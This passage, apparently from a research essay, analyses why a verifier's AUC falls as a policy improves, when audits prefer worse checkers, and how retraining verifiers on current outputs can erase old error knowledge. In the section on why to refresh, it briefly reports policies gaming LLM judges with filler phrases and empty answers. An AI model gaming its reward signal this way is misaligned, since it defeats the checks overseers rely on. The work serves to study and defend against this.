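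To see why, draw one success and one failure at random. With probability 1 − q, the failure violates F. Let A_own be the chance that the checker scores the success above such a failure, counting ties as half. With probability q, the failure satisfies F and violates only M. Let A_cross be the corresponding chance for these failures. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A perfect checker gives 1 to every output that satisfies F and 0 to every other output. It always scores a success above an output that violates F, so A_own = 1. It gives a success and an F-satisfying failure the same score, so A_cross = ½. Its AUC is therefore

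(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

which is 0.92 at q = 0.16 and 0.52 at q = 0.96. As the policy masters F, nearly all the remaining failures concern M, which the checker was never meant to judge.

The learned checker remained almost perfect at its own task, with an A_own of 0.997 before training and 0.995 after. If we put the published values into the formula, the change in q alone accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.41 fall in AUC. The match is approximate because the published values are averages over questions.

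The audit also becomes uninformative about A_own. Rearranging the formula gives

A_own = (AUC − q × A_cross) ÷ (1 − q)

where A_cross could be anything from 0 to 1. With the values from before training, A_own has to be at least 0.90. With those from after training, it could be anything at all. In general, the AUC gives no information about A_own once q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC.

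A verifier's AUC can fall early in the policy's training. In the engine experiment, the second condition was that the engine had the right mass. The researchers sampled designs every 250 steps in four training runs. In one run, q rose from 0.34 to 0.95 within the first 250 steps, and the feasibility checker's AUC fell to 0.54. In a run that rewarded only the right mass, q stayed between 0.28 and 0.41 and the AUC barely moved. Each reward had only one run, but each run shows how q and the AUC changed as a single policy trained.

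A real failure of the checker can cause the same fall. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of generator directly against the feasibility checker, the generator found designs that the checker scored 0.9999 for feasibility, although only 1.8% were feasible. Telling the two cases apart requires separate labels for F.

### When the audit prefers a worse checker

A developer might also use the AUC to choose between checkers. Suppose checker f is better than checker g at its own task, with an A_own higher by d_own. Checker g also picks up some information about M, so its A_cross is higher by d_cross. By the formula, the AUC of g minus the AUC of f is

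q × d_cross − (1 − q) × d_own

The audit therefore prefers g, the worse checker of F, whenever

q > d_own ÷ (d_own + d_cross)

For the engines, the exact feasibility test had an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, while the learned checker had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519. With these values, the learned checker is more accurate overall when q is above 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, and in the audit the learned checker scored 0.532 and the exact test 0.515. On GSM8K, the learned checker's A_cross was slightly below 0.5, so the exact test was better on both kinds of failure and there was no threshold.

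The effect was larger in a test on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. Here F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A simple word-count classifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 at detecting annoyance. Adding scores from a gratitude classifier reduced this to 0.570, but raised the AUC in the audit against both conditions from 0.442 to 0.681. The researchers had picked gratitude after searching the labels for a strong example. When they used disapproval instead, the audit scores differed by only 0.006, which could be chance. The test shows that a clearly worse checker can score higher in the audit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

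The probability of overall success has the highest AUC against overall success of any possible score. It is the right target for a verifier of overall correctness, but not for a checker of F. If the verifier can't detect the policy's remaining errors, its AUC falls because of a real loss of usefulness.

The straightforward way to fix a component audit is to label which failures violate F and measure the checker on those. When such failures are rare, this requires many labels, as does any audit of a rare error. In a simulation on another task with q = 0.99, more than a third of the samples of 100 labelled failures contained none of the relevant kind. To avoid this problem, Cieślak and Łubiński mix saved failures from the old policy back in at two known values of q, which gives two equations for A_own and A_cross. A developer who knows which saved failures violate F can also measure A_own on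 them directly. Both methods measure the checker on the old policy's failures, and the new policy's rare violations of F might look different.

### Retraining on electrocardiogram pipelines

A developer who reads the fall in AUC as a sign that the checker has become worse might retrain it on current outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effects of doing so, using a task in which language models configure software that detects heartbeats in electrocardiogram recordings. F means that the configuration is valid and stays within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. M means that it detects heartbeats accurately enough.

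The policies were Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. For each, the researchers trained a checker of F on outputs from before DPO. They used two types of checker, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, both of which read 55 features of the task and the configuration. They then trained the checkers further on outputs from after DPO, in three ways:

- with labels for overall success;
- with labels for F;
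- with labels for F, plus an equal number of random outputs from before DPO.

The recordings behind the test tasks came from 12 people. Each refresh used the tasks from six of these people, and the researchers tested the checker on the tasks from the other six. They repeated this for ten random splits. They also tested each checker on outputs from Gemma, a third model that had supplied no training data.

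DPO removed many of the failures that a checker of F needs as examples. Among the tasks on which a policy produced both successes and failures, the share with no violation of F rose from 13% to 100% for Llama and from 36% to 64–72% for Phi.

The table gives the AUC for F on outputs from before DPO. The AUC is the chance that the checker scores an output that satisfies F above one that doesn't.

| Policy and checker | Before refresh | Success labels | F labels | F labels and old outputs |
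|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neural network | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama, trees | 1.000 | 0.567 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Phi, neural network | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Phi, trees | 1.000 | 0.519 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Refreshing with success labels damaged the checker in every setting, as we would expect, because those labels mark a configuration as bad when it satisfies F but detects heartbeats poorly. The damage was greater on Gemma's outputs. When the checker filtered 16 candidates before a second model chose one, the damage raised the share of choices that violated F by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points and lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

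The AUC for F fell in all 40 paired comparisons. These comparisons come from ten overlapping splits of the same 12 people in each of four settings, so they aren't independent, and they mainly show that the result doesn't depend on who ended up in which half.

Even with correct labels for F, the AUC of the Llama trees fell to 0.765, probably because the refresh data contained so few violations of F that the added trees had almost nothing to separate. The neural network's AUC barely fell after training on the same data, so the drop also depends on the checker's learning method. When the retraining data included old outputs, every checker kept its AUC of 1.000.

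The researchers recorded six predictions before the run, and five held. A pilot had already informed three of the six, including the one that failed. The failed prediction was that refreshing Phi's checkers with success labels would raise their audit AUC by at least 0.05. Audit AUC rose by 0.042 for the neural network and fell by 0.012 for the trees, so the refresh harmed the checker without reliably improving even audit AUC, the metric that would have prompted the refresh.

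After seeing the results, they calculated what two automatic rules would have done. A rule that refreshes the checker with success labels whenever its audit AUC falls by 0.05 would have triggered a refresh in all four settings, reducing the average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719. A rule based on the AUC for F on a fixed set of old outputs would never have triggered one.

### How far the result carries

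The AUC formula, the value 1 − q/2 for a perfect checker, the limits on A_own and the threshold follow exactly from algebra and hold for any policy and any checker. Experiments are needed to determine whether training raises q and whether a refresh does harm. Training raises q only if the policy learns F faster than M.

The evidence for that harm is fairly narrow. It comes from an October 2026 preprint that used small checkers. The researchers did not refresh a verifier the size of a language model or use a refreshed verifier in reinforcement learning. Ordinary software can also test the limits on delay and memory exactly, so a developer would have little reason to train a checker for them. Finally, every checker started with a perfect AUC for F, so the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from refreshing.

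The result also concerns checkers of one condition. A verifier of overall correctness can't suffer from confusion between success labels and F labels, because it should predict overall correctness. It can still forget errors that are missing from its refresh data. This forgetting is the more general part of the result, and evidence from text classifiers gives it some further support.

In the Reddit test, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the annoyance classifier with correct labels but fewer annoyed comments. Its AUC was 0.679 with all 303 annoyed comments and 0.545 with eight. Adding 80 random comments to the eight raised the AUC only to 0.550, because on average four or five of the 80 were annoyed. Adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. When the task was to recognise world news among news articles, cutting the world news examples to eight lowered the AUC from 0.949 to 0.898, and adding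 80 back raised it to 0.938. These classifiers are again very simple, and the researchers planned none of these tests in advance, but the results agree with the electrocardiogram experiment.

### Why refresh at all

A verifier trained only on an old policy's errors has no examples of mistakes that policy never made, and training a policy against the verifier can produce new kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that a language-model judge rewarded for phrases that merely introduce an argument. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer who kept the verifier fixed and audited it only on old errors would have missed both failures.

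The rest of the evidence for refreshing the verifier is less direct, because it doesn't show how a verifier trained only on old outputs would have handled the same new errors. Pan and colleagues' verifier, which kept training on current outputs, caught more errors as the policy improved. Cui and colleagues credited much of their method's success to updating the reward model.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, though with models that generate images. A frozen verifier's scores agreed less and less with those of an outside panel as the policy changed. The researchers then ran five rounds of 2,000 training steps, updating the verifier after each round on current images it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each update and then fell again. The peak rank correlation in each round dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five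 rounds.

So a frozen verifier can go out of date, and retraining it on current outputs doesn't help much if the same verifier labels them, because any error it accepts becomes a training example labeled "correct". But the correlation may have fallen partly because training made the images more alike in quality, which would make them harder to rank even if the verifier were as good as before.

A verifier doesn't always need retraining when the policy improves. The best program verifier from Venkatkrishna and colleagues worked well on stronger models' programs when the errors were as obvious as those in its training data, but much less well on nearly correct programs. Retraining is therefore most likely to help when the kinds of errors have changed, not just the model making them.

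The same study suggests a way to make repeated retraining cheaper. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with DPO on verdicts collected in advance came close to one trained with full reinforcement learning, at less than a fifth of the cost. With 1.5 billion parameters, sampling new verdicts throughout training mattered much more. (The study calls this "on-policy" training, but it refers to new verdicts from the verifier, not new outputs from the policy it judges.)

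### Old errors and new ones together

A refresh set can contain both new outputs and old errors, so the arguments for refreshing and for keeping old errors are compatible. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses such a mix to train a single model that answers questions and judges its own answers against checklists. The verifier trains on examples with trusted labels and on the policy's current outputs, including its failures. The trusted examples keep its standard for a satisfied requirement from drifting as the policy changes, while the current outputs train it on the kind of answers it now has to judge. The method also penalises the verifier for accepting too much, so the results don't isolate the effect of the mix.

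*Soft-SVeRL* selects current outputs for reuse partly by how consistent the verifier's repeated verdicts are. This should remove many doubtful labels, but a convincing error that the verifier accepts every time could pass the filter with the wrong label. To label these errors correctly, the developer needs another source, such as a reference answer, a test that runs the program, or an expert.

Training the verifier on mistakes that the policy no longer makes can still be useful, because those mistakes can come back. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a policy uses openings that it could already produce. In its experiments, training models to follow instructions shifted their maths answers from step-by-step openings towards direct answers. A mistake that has disappeared from the samples may therefore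 only have become rare, and training for another goal could make it common again. Old mistakes may also appear if the developer uses the verifier on another policy or on unfamiliar questions.

An audit on current outputs alone could miss the loss. In the earlier example, nine tenths of the new policy's errors score like correct outputs and the rest resemble the old errors. The frozen verifier rejects 10% of the convincing errors and 80% of the old kind. Suppose that a refresh, with or without old errors, raises its TNR on the convincing errors to 50%, but that a refresh without old errors lowers its TNR on the old kind to 40%.

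| Verifier | TNR, convincing errors | TNR, old kind | TNR on the new policy | TNR on the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Refreshed on current outputs only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Refreshed with old errors included | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

On the new policy's outputs, both refreshed verifiers perform far better than the frozen one and almost equally well. They differ only on the old kind of error. Keeping old errors in the training set takes little extra work, because the developer has already labelled them. Setting some aside for testing would reveal any loss in the verifier's ability to catch them before deployment. The developer still has to recalibrate the refreshed verifier's scores for the current policy.
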